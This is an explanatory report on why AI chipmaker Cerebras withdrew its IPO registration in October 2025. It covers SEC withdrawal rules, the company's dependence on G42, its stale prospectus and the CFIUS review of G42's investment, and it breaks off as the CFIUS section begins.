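# Why Cerebras withdrew its IPO registration in October 2025

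## What is Cerebras, and how does a US company register and withdraw an IPO?

Cerebras Systems is a California company that makes computer chips for artificial intelligence, each about the size of a dinner plate. On 30 September 2024 it filed publicly for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. On 3 October 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion from private investors, it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that reviews such filings, to let it withdraw. It then filed again and sold shares to the public in May 2026.

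The possible reasons for the withdrawal include an outdated prospectus, a US national security review of an Abu Dhabi investor, Cerebras's dependence on that investor as a customer, late financial statements, and the company's private funding. Weighing them requires some knowledge of the company and of the rules for registering and withdrawing an IPO.

### The company and its chip

The founders incorporated Cerebras in April 2016, and the company is based in Sunnyvale, in Silicon Valley. Chipmakers normally print many copies of a chip on a silicon wafer, a thin disc, and then cut the wafer up. Cerebras keeps the wafer in one piece as a single processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine. The largest earlier chip measured about 840 square millimetres, according to Cerebras's final prospectus for its 2026 IPO. The current model, the WSE-3, measures 46,225 square millimetres, or a square about 21.5 centimetres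 on a side.

The size matters mostly because it leaves room for memory. Cerebras sells the chip mainly for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. A language model produces its answer roughly a word or part of a word at a time, and each time the processor has to read the model's stored numbers from memory again. Waiting for memory often limits the speed more than the arithmetic does. Graphics processors (GPUs), which most AI companies use, keep most of this data in separate memory chips beside the processor. The WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer itself, next to its 900,000 computing cores.

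Cerebras says the cores can read that memory at 21 petabytes (21 million gigabytes) a second, 2,625 times the rate of a B200, a GPU package from the market leader Nvidia. At that rate, the WSE-3 could read its whole memory in about two millionths of a second, while a B200 would take about five thousandths of a second to read the same amount of data. The gain for customers is smaller. Cerebras claims its systems produce answers "up to 15 times faster" than leading GPU systems on open-source models.

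Each chip comes inside a complete machine, the CS-3, with its own power supply and cooling. Customers can buy these machines for their own data centres or rent computing time through Cerebras' cloud service or a partner's. Renters pay by the month or by the amount of text a model processes. Cerebras' revenue has historically come from selling machines, and its cloud business is newer.

### From confidential draft to first sale

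A US company that wants to sell shares to the public must first register the sale with the SEC. For an IPO, it files a registration statement on Form S-1. The main part of the S-1 is the prospectus, in which the company tells investors about its business, accounts and risks.

The JOBS Act, a 2012 law, lets an "emerging growth company" submit a draft S-1 for SEC staff to review before the public can see it, as the SEC's *Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Cerebras used this category, which now covers newer companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion. The SEC does not post drafts on EDGAR, its public database, when they arrive, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes in *Securities and Exchange Commission Expands Nonpublic Review Process for Draft Registration Statements*. A draft needs no signatures, and there is no fee to submit one because it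 is not yet legally a filing, according to the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024).

Cerebras submitted its first draft on 17 June 2024. An emerging growth company may leave out accounts that it expects to replace by the time of the sale, and Cerebras' *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024) left out its first-quarter results on this basis. It also left blank the number of shares, the price, the stock exchange and the ticker symbol. On 31 July Cerebras announced that it had submitted a draft, in a short notice that gave no size or price for the offering.

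SEC staff then read the draft and send written comments. They give every IPO a full review, which typically takes 90 to 150 days, according to the law firm Orrick's *Tips for Successful SEC Staff Review of Your IPO*. The company answers each comment by letter and revises the draft where necessary, which may take several rounds. Staff check whether the company has followed the disclosure and accounting rules. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) states that they do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. For example, they could press Cerebras to describe its reliance on one customer more clearly, but they would not assess whether that reliance is wise.

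By 29 August 2024 Cerebras had submitted a third draft, which now included the ticker symbol, CBRS, but still left the price range blank. More banks had also joined the offering. In June the company had written that it expected its inference to run 10 times faster than GPU platforms, and in August it reported benchmark results of more than 10 times.

To go ahead, a company must publish its S-1 and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. The published S-1 must be complete, with signatures and signed audit reports, and the company pays the registration fee when it files. Cerebras published its S-1 on 30 September 2024, 105 days after its first draft. It announced eleven underwriters, the banks that buy new shares from a company and resell them to investors. It had not yet decided how many shares to sell or at what price. Under the 15-day rule, it could have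 begun marketing in mid-October.

After the public filing, the company files amendments that answer any further comments from SEC staff and update the accounts. One amendment gives the number of shares and a price range. The company's managers and bankers then go on a roadshow, a series of presentations to large investors, and use the investors' orders to judge what price the shares can fetch. When SEC staff have no comments left, the company and its lead underwriters request a date for the registration to take effect, under the rule *Acceleration of effective date* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Nobody may sell the shares or accept an offer to buy them until the registration takes effect, which is called effectiveness. The company and the banks settle the final price at about the same time, and trading follows.

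The first attempt reached none of these later steps. On the day of the withdrawal, the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital wrote in *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025) that Cerebras had not updated its prospectus since September 2024. The $800 million in that title is the firm's own estimate, because Cerebras "never set terms", according to the firm's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026).

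Cerebras's second attempt gives a sense of the normal pace. The company published its new S-1 on 17 April 2026 and announced the roadshow and a price range of $115 to $125 a share on 4 May. The final prospectus followed on 13 May, 26 days after the public filing. Cerebras withdrew the first S-1 after it had been public for 368 days, without having published a price range.

### How a withdrawal works

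An S-1 can sit unused for that long because it does not take effect by default. Cerebras included a standard clause on the cover of its drafts that postpones the effective date until the company or the SEC acts. The SEC can declare a dormant registration abandoned under a rule that FindLaw reproduces as *Procedure with respect to abandoned registration statements and post-effective amendments*. A company that wants to withdraw its registration files a request, Form RW, under Rule 477 of the Securities Act.

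The SEC gave the withdrawal rule its main features in 2001. Before then, a company had to wait for the agency's consent. Under the SEC's *Integration of Abandoned Offerings*, a request to withdraw an entire registration before it takes effect counts as granted when it is filed, unless the SEC objects within 15 calendar days. Cerebras filed its request late on Friday 3 October 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). The withdrawal therefore dates from that day, although the SEC had until 18 October to object.

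The company must sign the request, confirm that it sold no securities in the offering, and "state fully" its grounds for withdrawal. The duties to sign and to give grounds were still in force in 2026, when the SEC described them in *Agency Information Collection Activities*, a notice about the rule's paperwork. The 2001 release does not list acceptable grounds, and approval is automatic unless the SEC intervenes, so a company can give a brief and general explanation. A withdrawal request is therefore unlikely to give a full account of the company's motives.

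Judging by a report in Verdict, a business technology news site, Cerebras' letter covered the required points. The company wrote that it had sold no securities under the S-1, which had never become effective. It also requested a formal order confirming the withdrawal and asked the SEC to return or destroy any supplementary material it had supplied during the review. Under Rule 477, the withdrawn S-1 and the request both remain in the SEC's public files, so anyone can still read the September 2024 prospectus.

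A company can no longer use Rule 477 to withdraw a registration once it has sold even one share under it, according to SEC staff answers that the accounting firm PwC reproduces in *Section 249 Rule 477*. Cerebras had not sold any shares under its registration.

The SEC does not refund the registration fee, but Rule 457(p) lets a company apply the fee for unsold shares toward the fee for a later registration filed within five years of the first. For Cerebras, that period runs to the end of September 2029. The credit is available only after the offering has ended or the company has withdrawn the registration, as SEC staff explain in PwC's *Section 240 Rule 457*. Verdict reported that Cerebras asked for the credit.

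When the SEC wrote these rules, it counted 851 withdrawn registrations between 1995 and 1999, with an average fee of $22,962. Fee levels have changed since, but a saving of about that size is very unlikely to have influenced a company that had just raised $1.1 billion.

### Amending the old S-1 or starting again

Cerebras could have replaced its old prospectus without withdrawing, by amending the S-1 already on file. An amendment would have kept the existing registration and its fee in use, and the filing had met the 15-day requirement long ago. SEC staff would also have been reading a revision of a document they knew.

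The drawback of amending a public S-1 is that each amendment becomes public as soon as the company files it. Competitors, customers and reporters would have seen new accounts and risk warnings while SEC staff might still have had questions about them, as well as every later correction and any further delay. The SEC once let companies that were already in registration when the JOBS Act became law in 2012 switch from public to confidential amendments without withdrawing, according to the law firm Cooley's *SEC Posts FAQs re Confidential Submission of Registration Statements*. That offer did not cover Cerebras, which filed twelve years later.

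A company that files a new confidential draft can answer comments, replace weak passages, wait for better results or drop the plan without disclosing that a draft exists. If the IPO goes ahead, the company must publish every draft before the roadshow. *SEC Expands Accommodations for Issuers Submitting Draft Registration Statements* (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains that, among other changes, companies have been able to leave the underwriters' names out of a first draft since March 2025, which helps a company that is still choosing its banks. Cerebras changed its underwriters between its two attempts, and Morgan Stanley, which was not among the eleven banks in 2024, headed the list in 2026.

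The main drawback of this route is delay, because a new S-1 requires a new review, which takes three to five months by Orrick's figures. SEC staff do allow a company to refer back to exhibits from a withdrawn S-1 instead of filing them again. The prospectus needed extensive rewriting under either route, because more than a year had passed and the SEC limits how old a company's accounts may be at the time of a sale.

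Cerebras chose to start again with an S-1 in April 2026, which has its own file number, 333-295145, and is legally a new registration. The October 2025 withdrawal alone doesn't show whether the company had lost interest in going public or was about to prepare a better S-1, because the procedure is the same in both cases and costs little.

### Timeline, June 2024 to May 2026

In October 2025, Cerebras withdrew the S-1 it had published in September 2024. The confidential filing reported in March 2026, and later mentioned in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026), was part of its second IPO attempt.

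| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June 2024 | Cerebras submits its first confidential draft S-1 |
| 31 July 2024 | It announces the submission |
| 29 August 2024 | It submits a third draft |
| 30 September 2024 | It files the S-1 publicly, without a price range |
| Late September 2025 | It raises $1.1 billion in a private round, Series G |
| 3 October 2025 | It withdraws the S-1 of September 2024 |
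| December 2025 | It submits a new draft confidentially |
| February 2026 | It raises a further private round, Series H |
| March 2026 | News organisations report the confidential filing |
| 17 April 2026 | Cerebras announces its second public S-1, again without a price range |
| 4 May 2026 | It announces the roadshow and a range of $115 to $125 a share |
| 13 May 2026 | It issues the final prospectus, for 30 million shares at $185 each |

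## What happened in the week of the withdrawal, and what reason did Cerebras give?

Cerebras told the SEC only that it did not intend to carry out the offering for now. Later that day and over the weekend, the company and its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said it had withdrawn because the 2024 prospectus was out of date and Cerebras wanted to replace it. That is plausible, but it does not explain why the company withdrew the S-1 instead of amending it, or why it did so that week.

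### Tuesday 30 September: the funding announcement

Exactly a year after publishing its S-1, Cerebras announced that it had raised $1.1 billion from private investors. In the press release, Cerebras (2025) said it planned to spend the money on chip design, US manufacturing and data centres, but did not mention the IPO.

Feldman told CNBC that Cerebras still intended to go public and that the private round did not indicate "a preference for one or the other", according to Newsio's copy of the story, *AI chip company Cerebras raises $1 billion in pre-IPO funding round* (2025). He also said that anyone would be proud to have the new investors "cornerstone your IPO", meaning commit early to buy a large part of the offering. In May he had told reporters he hoped to list in 2025. On Tuesday he declined to discuss recent financial results.

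Feldman gave the technology news site TechCrunch a similar answer. Szkutak (2025) reported in *A year after filing to IPO, still-private Cerebras Systems raises $1.1B* that he would not give specifics about an IPO. He said Cerebras was following a common path for late-stage start-ups, which is to raise a large round from investors who mostly buy public shares, and then list. Bloomberg Law reported that he had also said the funding would not affect the company's plans to go public.

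Tuesday's interviews gave readers little reason to expect Friday's filing to withdraw the S-1. Neither CNBC nor TechCrunch reported any mention of a withdrawal, though Feldman's remarks were consistent with one, since a company can withdraw one S-1 and file another.

### Friday 3 October: the letter to the SEC

Bloomberg Law reported the withdrawal request at 5:33 p.m. Washington time. Cerebras wrote that it "does not intend to conduct the proposed offering" described in the S-1 "at this time", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025).

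Cerebras's statement that it had decided not to go ahead with the offering adds little to the request, since the same is true of any company that withdraws an S-1. The wording leaves room for a later or different offering. CNBC reported that Cerebras had not provided a reason, and Verdict reported that it had "cited no specific reason".

The rest of the letter was procedural, including a request for a fee credit. That request is weak evidence of the company's plans, because a company that didn't intend to attempt another IPO could also make it at no cost.

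Some later accounts give reasons that Cerebras did not state. One online analysis, *The $1.1 Billion Validation—and the 87% Problem* (2025), claims that Cerebras withdrew "citing market conditions and regulatory complexities". Neither reason appears in the sentence SiliconANGLE quoted, Verdict's summary of the letter, or the explanations Cerebras gave over the following days. Market conditions would also have been an odd reason, because Reuters' *AI chip firm Cerebras files to withdraw highly anticipated US listing* (2025) described a recovery in US IPOs and a warm reception for recent listings, such as that of Fermi, a data centre property company.

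### Friday to Sunday: the explanation

On Friday a spokesperson told CNBC that Cerebras still hoped to go public as soon as possible. The spokesperson said Feldman thought the 2024 prospectus was out of date, especially given developments in AI.

Cerebras then posted a statement on LinkedIn, and SiliconANGLE added the text to its article. The statement begins "On Friday", so the company probably posted it over the weekend. Cerebras wrote that the S-1 had "become stale and no longer reflected the current state of our business". It said it had record revenue in 2024, was on track for another record in 2025, and had an inference business that was "growing exponentially". It also cited the new funding and noted that the investors leading the round were major buyers of shares in IPOs.

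In the same statement, Cerebras called the withdrawal an "administrative step". It promised to file a new offering document "at a time of our choosing" to reflect these changes. It also said that withdrawing and refiling would have "no impact on the planned timing of our IPO".

Late on Sunday 5 October, Feldman admitted in his own LinkedIn post that the company had made a mistake by not explaining the withdrawal immediately, according to another CNBC story, Newsio's *Cerebras CEO explains IPO withdrawal, says it still intends to go public*. He wrote that the business had improved and that Cerebras had withdrawn so it could "re-file with updated financials" and a description of its current strategy. He added that the 2024 filing did not name some of the new investors. These included Tiger Global and 1789 Capital, an investment firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Feldman thought a new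 filing would help potential investors "better understand the value of the business", but he gave no date for it.

These statements are consistent with one another and with the letter. But Cerebras had an obvious interest in presenting the withdrawal favourably, and it published most of the explanation after the news had spread.

### What Cerebras left unexplained

Cerebras's claim that the prospectus was out of date is plausible, since the company had not updated it for a year. But the prospectus had been ageing for months, so its age does not explain why Cerebras withdrew the registration on 3 October. Of the changes the company listed, only the new funding dated from that week.

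Cerebras also gave little evidence of how much the business had improved, as its statement contained no revenue figures. The record year in 2024 was not much of a surprise, because the old S-1 already showed revenue of $136.4 million for the first half of 2024, more than in all of 2023. The growth in 2025 was newer information, but investors could not yet check it.

A company can amend an outdated prospectus without withdrawing its registration. Cerebras did not explain why it preferred a new S-1 to an amendment, and in its LinkedIn statement it did not mention the most obvious advantage of a new filing, a confidential review.

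The statement does not mention G42 either, and neither do the parts of Feldman's post that CNBC quoted. The company's dependence on G42 and the national security review of G42's investment had been the main public concerns about the IPO since 2024. Cerebras also did not say whether its audited 2024 accounts were ready to publish. Feldman's promise of "updated financials" could refer to finished accounts or to ones that still needed work.

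The claim about timing is hard to test, because Cerebras had never published a planned date. Feldman had said only, in May, that he hoped to list in 2025. SEC staff typically take at least 90 days to review a new S-1, so even if Cerebras had submitted a new draft on the day of the withdrawal, a normal review would have lasted until about 1 January 2026. Withdrawing therefore made a 2025 listing very unlikely. The claim is easier to believe if the company had already moved its target to 2026. It did not submit the new draft until December.

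On Monday 6 October the venture capital podcast 20VC released an interview with Feldman titled *Cerebras CEO, Andrew Feldman on Why Raise $1BN and Delay the IPO* (2025). The word "delay" may have been the podcast's choice, but it seems to conflict with the company's claim that the timing had not changed. 20VC also wrote in the episode description that Cerebras was "filing to go public soon".

### Did the government shutdown cause the withdrawal?

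Much of the US federal government shut down on Wednesday 1 October, after Congress failed to agree on funding. The Division of Corporation Finance, the SEC office that reviews S-1s, had stopped acting on requests to declare registrations effective at 5:30 p.m. the day before, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Initial Impacts of the Government Shutdown on SEC Operations* (2025). From Wednesday, only a few of the division's staff were available to answer questions about fees and emergency relief. The SEC kept its filing system, EDGAR, open, so a company could still file an S-1 or an amendment, but it could not expect a normal review.

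The shutdown did not prevent Cerebras from withdrawing. A withdrawal counts as granted on filing unless the SEC objects, so no staff had to approve it. It's less clear whether the shutdown gave the company a reason to withdraw.

The shutdown blocked the usual last step of an IPO, in which the SEC declares the registration effective. Companies could instead remove the clause that delays effectiveness, and the S-1 would take effect automatically in 20 days. Companies normally use Rule 430A to leave the final price out of the S-1 until the last moment, but on 3 October the rule covered only registrations that the SEC itself declared effective. A company using the 20-day route would therefore have had to set its price almost three weeks before selling any shares, and the market could have moved a long way in that time.

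The SEC relaxed this on 9 October, when its staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left out the Rule 430A information, according to the law firm Goodwin's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Updates Guidance* (2025). Cerebras had withdrawn by then, and the change probably would not have helped it anyway, because its prospectus still contained year-old accounts and it had not begun to market the shares. The shutdown mainly hurt companies that were about to sell shares, and Cerebras was months away from that.

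Gibson Dunn advised companies to consider withdrawing a registration during a shutdown if it would otherwise take effect automatically before they were ready. That advice concerned registrations under the Securities Exchange Act, which is not the law that governs an S-1. Cerebras did not face this risk because its S-1 included the delaying clause.

The shutdown may have slightly reduced the disadvantage of withdrawing, because an amended S-1's usual head start in review mattered less while the SEC was not reviewing filings. Cerebras could still have filed an amendment and waited. Many companies did something similar, submitting more than 900 registration statements during the shutdown, according to *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Issues Guidance Following Government Shutdown* (Bergman, 2025).

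The spokesperson told CNBC that the shutdown was not a factor in the decision. The filing rules support that denial, and the timing was probably a coincidence.

### Rival explanations

Some outside observers suspected that the new funding was the real reason for the withdrawal. Josef Schuster, who runs the IPO research firm IPOX, told Reuters it was "of no surprise" that Cerebras was holding off after such a large fundraising. He called the decision "company-specific" and described sentiment toward US IPOs as "exceptionally strong" (Srivastava, 2025, *AI chip firm Cerebras Systems files to withdraw*). SiliconANGLE wrote that it was unclear whether the funding and the withdrawal were connected, but that a connection "seems likely".

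Schuster's explanation overlaps with the official one, because Cerebras also cited the funding as a reason to rewrite the prospectus. But according to Cerebras, the IPO was still on schedule and investors needed to know about the new funding first, whereas Schuster's view is that the funding allowed the company to wait.

SiliconANGLE also mentioned two earlier withdrawals with very different reasons. The office rental company WeWork withdrew in 2019 after investors questioned whether its business was viable. The software company AppDynamics cancelled its IPO in 2017 because Cisco had offered to buy it for billions of dollars.

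In December 2025 the news site Semafor wrote in *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) that Cerebras had pulled its prospectus "amid scrutiny from US regulators". Semafor did not name the regulators or say that their scrutiny caused the withdrawal, but it cited Reuters for the claim that Cerebras's ties to G42 had delayed its IPO plans. A national security review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) had held up the first attempt. But Cerebras announced in March 2025 that the committee had cleared G42's investment, so any account that attributes the withdrawal to the review has to explain why it came about six months after the clearance.

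Some later reports conflate the 2024 delay with the 2025 withdrawal. The Next Web's *AI chipmaker Cerebras targets up to $4bn IPO at $40bn valuation* (2026) opens with a "CFIUS-induced retreat in 2024", though it later dates the withdrawal to October 2025. The IPO stalled in 2024 during the review, but the S-1 stayed on file. Fortune's *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* (2026) correctly places the filing in 2024 and the withdrawal in 2025.

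CNBC reported that, soon after the S-1 became public, critics said Cerebras relied too heavily on one customer. Fortune listed customer concentration among investors' worries in 2024, along with the company's ties to G42 and Feldman's old guilty plea in an accounting case, but did not name any of these as the cause of the withdrawal. If customer concentration did play a part, Cerebras would have had good reason to wait until it could show investors a wider range of customers. Feldman seems to have been willing to discuss the subject, since the topics 20VC listed for its 6 October interview with him include "Why 80% of our Revenues are in the UAE".

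## What did the 2024 prospectus say, and how far had it fallen behind by October 2025?

In its September 2024 prospectus, Cerebras described a fast-growing business that mostly sold computers, mainly to one customer, G42. By October 2025 it was fair to call the prospectus stale, because its newest accounts were 15 months old, important contract deadlines had passed, and the company was focusing much more on inference. But newer accounts would have shown almost the same dependence on G42.

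### A hardware business with one large buyer

Cerebras' revenue rose from $24.6 million in 2022 to $78.7 million in 2023. In the first half of 2024 it was $136.4 million, almost 16 times as much as in the first half of 2023, according to the *Prospectus Summary*, the opening chapter of the company's S-1. Cerebras still made a net loss of $66.6 million for the half-year.

Machine sales made up $104.3 million of that revenue, or 76%. The other $32.1 million came from services, including support contracts, rented computing time and custom AI models. Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO* called the company "a play on on-premises generative AI", meaning a bet on customers installing AI computers in their own data centres.

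The main customer was G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose owners included a government investment fund and Microsoft. G42 supplied $119.1 million of the half-year's $136.4 million in revenue, according to *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42*, a note on the filing by the research firm Sacra. Cerebras gave this share as 87% in the S-1's *Risk Factors*. All other customers together spent $17.3 million.

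Little of that $17.3 million was for hardware. G42 accounted for 97% of hardware revenue, about $101 million, so all other customers combined bought only about $3 million of hardware in six months. The remaining $14 million or so was for services. The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer* noted how little government agencies and large cloud companies had spent on Cerebras systems. The new customers Cerebras mentioned in *Business*, the S-1's chapter on products and strategy, included a European AI company whose first order was just over $4 million.

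Sales to other customers were growing, though. The $17.3 million was about twice what Cerebras had earned from all its customers, including G42, in the first half of 2023.

Cerebras's dependence on large customers was extreme, even for a young company that sells expensive equipment. In his *Quick S-1 Teardown*, the venture capitalist Matt Turck compared it with C3, an AI software company whose revenue he had considered highly concentrated when it went public. C3's two largest customers had together supplied 26% of its revenue.

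Selling so much to one buyer also reduced Cerebras's profit on each sale. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of products and services, fell from 50.5% in the first half of 2023 to 41.1% a year later. Sacra's *Cerebras Margins Compressed by G42 Discount* attributes the fall to discounted hardware for one very large customer and to a smaller share of services, which usually have higher margins. Cerebras's accounts fit that explanation, showing a gross margin of about 36% on hardware and 57% on services in the first half of 2024.

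### G42's promise to buy $1.43 billion of products and services

G42 bought cloud computing time from Cerebras in the second quarter of 2023 and ordered its first large cluster of machines in the third. Two bigger agreements followed in 2024, which Cerebras described in the S-1's management discussion.

Under the first agreement, signed in April, G42 or an affiliate intended to order at least $300 million of products and services. G42 prepaid the $300 million in May so that Cerebras could pay the suppliers who would make the equipment.

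In the second agreement, signed in May, G42 promised to buy about $1.43 billion of machines, installation and support, or to have another organisation buy them. G42 had to ensure that Cerebras received full prepayment and matching binding orders before 28 February 2025. In return, Cerebras agreed to certain prices until the end of 2025. The commitment was about seven times Cerebras's revenue over the previous twelve months.

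By the time Cerebras filed the S-1, orders covered a little over a third of the commitment. G42 ordered $178.7 million of systems and services in July 2024. In September, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, agreed to buy $350 million worth and paid in advance. G42 had five months to order the remaining $900 million or so, or find another buyer for it.

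MBZUAI's order reduced the amount that G42 had to buy itself but did not add to the $1.43 billion. G42 told Cerebras that it expected any outside buyer to pay G42 or its affiliates to run the machines in buildings those companies leased.

The value of the $1.43 billion therefore depended largely on whether one customer, G42, kept its promise. Cerebras warned in *Risk Factors* that G42 might become unable or unwilling to carry out its contracts, need less computing power than before, or buy more from competitors.

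### Why an advance payment is a liability

Cerebras records revenue from a machine when the customer takes control of it, usually on shipment or delivery, or once it meets the acceptance terms in the contract. If the customer pays before then, the payment does not yet count as revenue, and Cerebras owes the customer either the machine or a refund.

For this reason, G42's money appeared as a liability on the June 2024 balance sheet, as $300.049 million of "customer deposits", according to the financial publication Argaam Weekend. If Cerebras then delivered a $50 million cluster covered by the deposit, it would receive no new cash at delivery. It would reduce the deposit by $50 million, record $50 million of revenue, and deduct the cost of the machines from that revenue.

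If G42 did not place the orders, it could demand a refund of any part of the $300 million that Cerebras had not yet paid to suppliers. It would also gain the rights to any inventory that Cerebras had bought with the rest.

The deposit made the company's cash flow look much stronger than its earnings. Cerebras reported $311.8 million of cash from operations in the first half of 2024, despite its net loss. Excluding the deposit, the figure was about $12 million. MBZUAI's $350 million arrived in September, after the period these accounts covered.

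Advance payments from G42 let Cerebras build expensive machines without first raising all the money elsewhere, and gave G42 access to much of Cerebras's early production. But they also meant that Cerebras relied on G42 for working cash as well as sales, so losing this one customer would have hurt both.

### Feldman's conviction and other concerns

Investors also had to consider a legal case related to Feldman's time at Riverstone Networks, a maker of networking equipment where he was a vice president from 2000 to 2003. Cerebras described the case in the S-1's chapter on management, under the heading "Involvement in Certain Legal Proceedings".

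The SEC sued six people, including Feldman, over sales in 2001 and 2002 that it said Riverstone had accounted for improperly. It alleged that he had "negotiated, reviewed, approved, or was otherwise aware of" these sales and had helped Riverstone break securities law. In December 2007 Feldman pleaded guilty to one criminal count of circumventing a company's accounting controls, in a US Department of Justice case over the same alleged facts. He received three years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

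Feldman settled the SEC's civil case in 2008 without admitting or denying the allegations. He agreed to pay $289,507 plus interest and accepted a permanent court order against breaking federal securities laws.

Weinberg suggested that the conviction might dampen investors' enthusiasm for the IPO in *Cerebras CEO's Past Felony Conviction Hangs Over IPO Listing*, an article in the technology publication The Information. Weinberg called the crime "an accounting fraud felony". Cerebras's description is narrower, because Feldman pleaded guilty to a count concerning accounting controls. The case was still relevant to anyone deciding whether to trust Cerebras's accounts, especially as the company had disclosed weaknesses in its financial controls.

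The case is not a good explanation for the withdrawal. It was almost 17 years old when Cerebras filed the S-1, which disclosed it. Withdrawing would not have hidden it, because a new prospectus would raise the same question about the chief executive.

Export rules were a more practical risk. Cerebras needed a US licence to send its machines to the United Arab Emirates, and it had one for shipping the CS-2, its previous model, to G42. All the machines G42 had bought or ordered so far were in the United States or planned for use there, so they needed no export licence. Cerebras warned that the US government could tighten the rules or refuse later licences, which would matter more if G42 wanted machines in the UAE.

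Cerebras also depended on a single manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, for all its wafers, and had no long-term supply commitment. It competed with Nvidia, which had far more money and widely used software. These risks are common for small chip companies and probably worried investors less than G42 did.

### What had become out of date

The accounts were the most clearly outdated part of the prospectus. On the day of the withdrawal, Renaissance Capital was still citing Cerebras's revenue of $206 million for the 12 months to June 2024. Cerebras later reported revenue of $290.3 million for all of 2024, almost 3.7 times the 2023 figure. An investor in October 2025 needed the full 2024 results, results from 2025, and management's explanation of both.

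The annual figures make revenue growth within 2024 look faster than it was. Revenue was $136.4 million in the first half and $153.9 million in the second (the year's total minus the first half), an increase of about 13%.

The account of G42's contracts also needed rewriting. The S-1 described the payment deadline of 28 February 2025 as a future event, but by October it had passed seven months earlier. Readers could not tell from the filing whether G42 had arranged the remaining orders and payments. Even if all of Cerebras's revenue in the second half of 2024 had counted toward G42's $1.43 billion commitment, almost $1.3 billion of products and services would have been left to deliver after 2024. Investors could not sensibly estimate future sales without knowing what had happened to that commitment.

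The 2024 prospectus was less clearly out of date on inference, which it already covered. Cerebras had launched its inference cloud in August 2024, a month before the public filing. In the prospectus, it explained how developers could send requests to AI models running on its machines and included speed comparisons with GPUs.

But the inference service was too new to have much of a record. Cerebras did not report inference revenue separately. It estimated the 2024 market for inference hardware and services at $43 billion, compared with $72 billion for training. It also warned that its inference product might not win many customers.

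A year later Cerebras said this business was growing exponentially. Bloomberg Law called the company a "data center operator and maker of artificial intelligence chips", quite different from Constellation's description in 2024. Cerebras began the *Prospectus Summary* of its second S-1, published in 2026, with "We are building the fastest AI infrastructure in the world." In 2024 it had introduced itself as a designer of processors for training and inference.

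The difference matters to investors because selling inference involves different costs and risks from selling machines. When Cerebras sells a machine, it normally records the hardware revenue at delivery, and the customer bears the risk that the machine will sit idle. When it runs a cloud service, it has to provide the machines, space and electricity first, and it earns the revenue over the length of the contract. It therefore needs more money at the start and bears the loss if too few customers sign up. If inference had become central to its plans, Cerebras had to revise its explanation of costs and risks as well as its product description.

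Without revenue figures, investors could not tell how far the business had moved in that direction, and the word "exponentially" could describe fast growth from a very small base.

Other changes were good for Cerebras and did not need a new prospectus. In 2024 its data centres were in California, and it managed another in Texas for a customer. In March 2025 it announced six new data centres for inference in North America and Europe. It also gained inference customers, including Meta and the French AI company Mistral. Cerebras could have described the sites and customers in a few added paragraphs, though any large related leases or equipment purchases would have belonged in the updated accounts and risk warnings.

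Cerebras could not responsibly have sold shares using the 2024 prospectus without updating the accounts and what it said about the G42 contracts and the economics of inference, but it could have made those updates in an amendment.

### Had dependence on G42 fallen?

G42's share of Cerebras's revenue rose slightly, from 83% in 2023 to 85% in 2024. The table separates G42 from all other customers. The figures for the second half of 2024 are the full-year figures minus the first-half figures, so the G42 amounts in the last two rows are approximate.

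| Period | Total revenue | From G42 | G42's share | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $78.7 million | $65.1 million | 83% | $13.6 million |
| First half of 2024 | $136.4 million | $119.1 million | 87% | $17.3 million |
| Second half of 2024 | $153.9 million | about $128 million | about 83% | about $26 million |
| All of 2024 | $290.3 million | about $247 million | 85% | about $44 million |

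Customers other than G42 spent about 50% more in the second half of 2024 than in the first, and roughly three times as much over the full year as in 2023. But G42's spending also grew, from a much larger base, so its share of the total hardly changed.

Cerebras's reliance on G42 in 2025 is harder to judge from what the company had published by October. MBZUAI became its largest customer that year, which reduced G42's share, but this was partly a change in whom Cerebras billed. In its August 2024 draft, Cerebras defined "customers" as the parties it invoiced directly, so a purchase by MBZUAI counted as revenue from a different customer even when it fulfilled G42's own commitment and G42 or an affiliate ran the machines.

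A fall in G42's share could therefore make Cerebras's sales look more widely spread than they were. 20VC's list of interview topics put 80% of revenue in the United Arab Emirates. That figure is unaudited and has no stated period, but it suggests that new inference customers had not yet replaced the business from Abu Dhabi.

If Cerebras had amended the S-1 in October 2025, its newest full-year accounts would have been those for 2024, when G42 provided 85% of revenue. By waiting for the full-year 2025 accounts, it might be able to report a lower share for G42, and its inference business would have more time to grow. There is no direct evidence that these advantages influenced the decision to withdraw.

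## Was the national security review of G42 still an obstacle?

The national security review of G42's investment ended six months before Cerebras withdrew its S-1. On 27 March 2025 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) let the companies withdraw G42's planned share purchase from review. The deadline for the purchase passed on 15 April without a sale, so by October the committee had no pending deal to block. But the review had delayed the IPO while the 2024 prospectus was still fairly current. To end the review, Cerebras and G42 agreed to drop terms that were an important part of that prospectus.

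### What CFIUS can review

CFIUS is a group of US government departments, led by the Treasury, that examines foreign investments in US businesses for national security risks. It can clear a deal, negotiate conditions, or refer the deal to the president, who can block it. If the investor already owns the shares, the president can order a sale.

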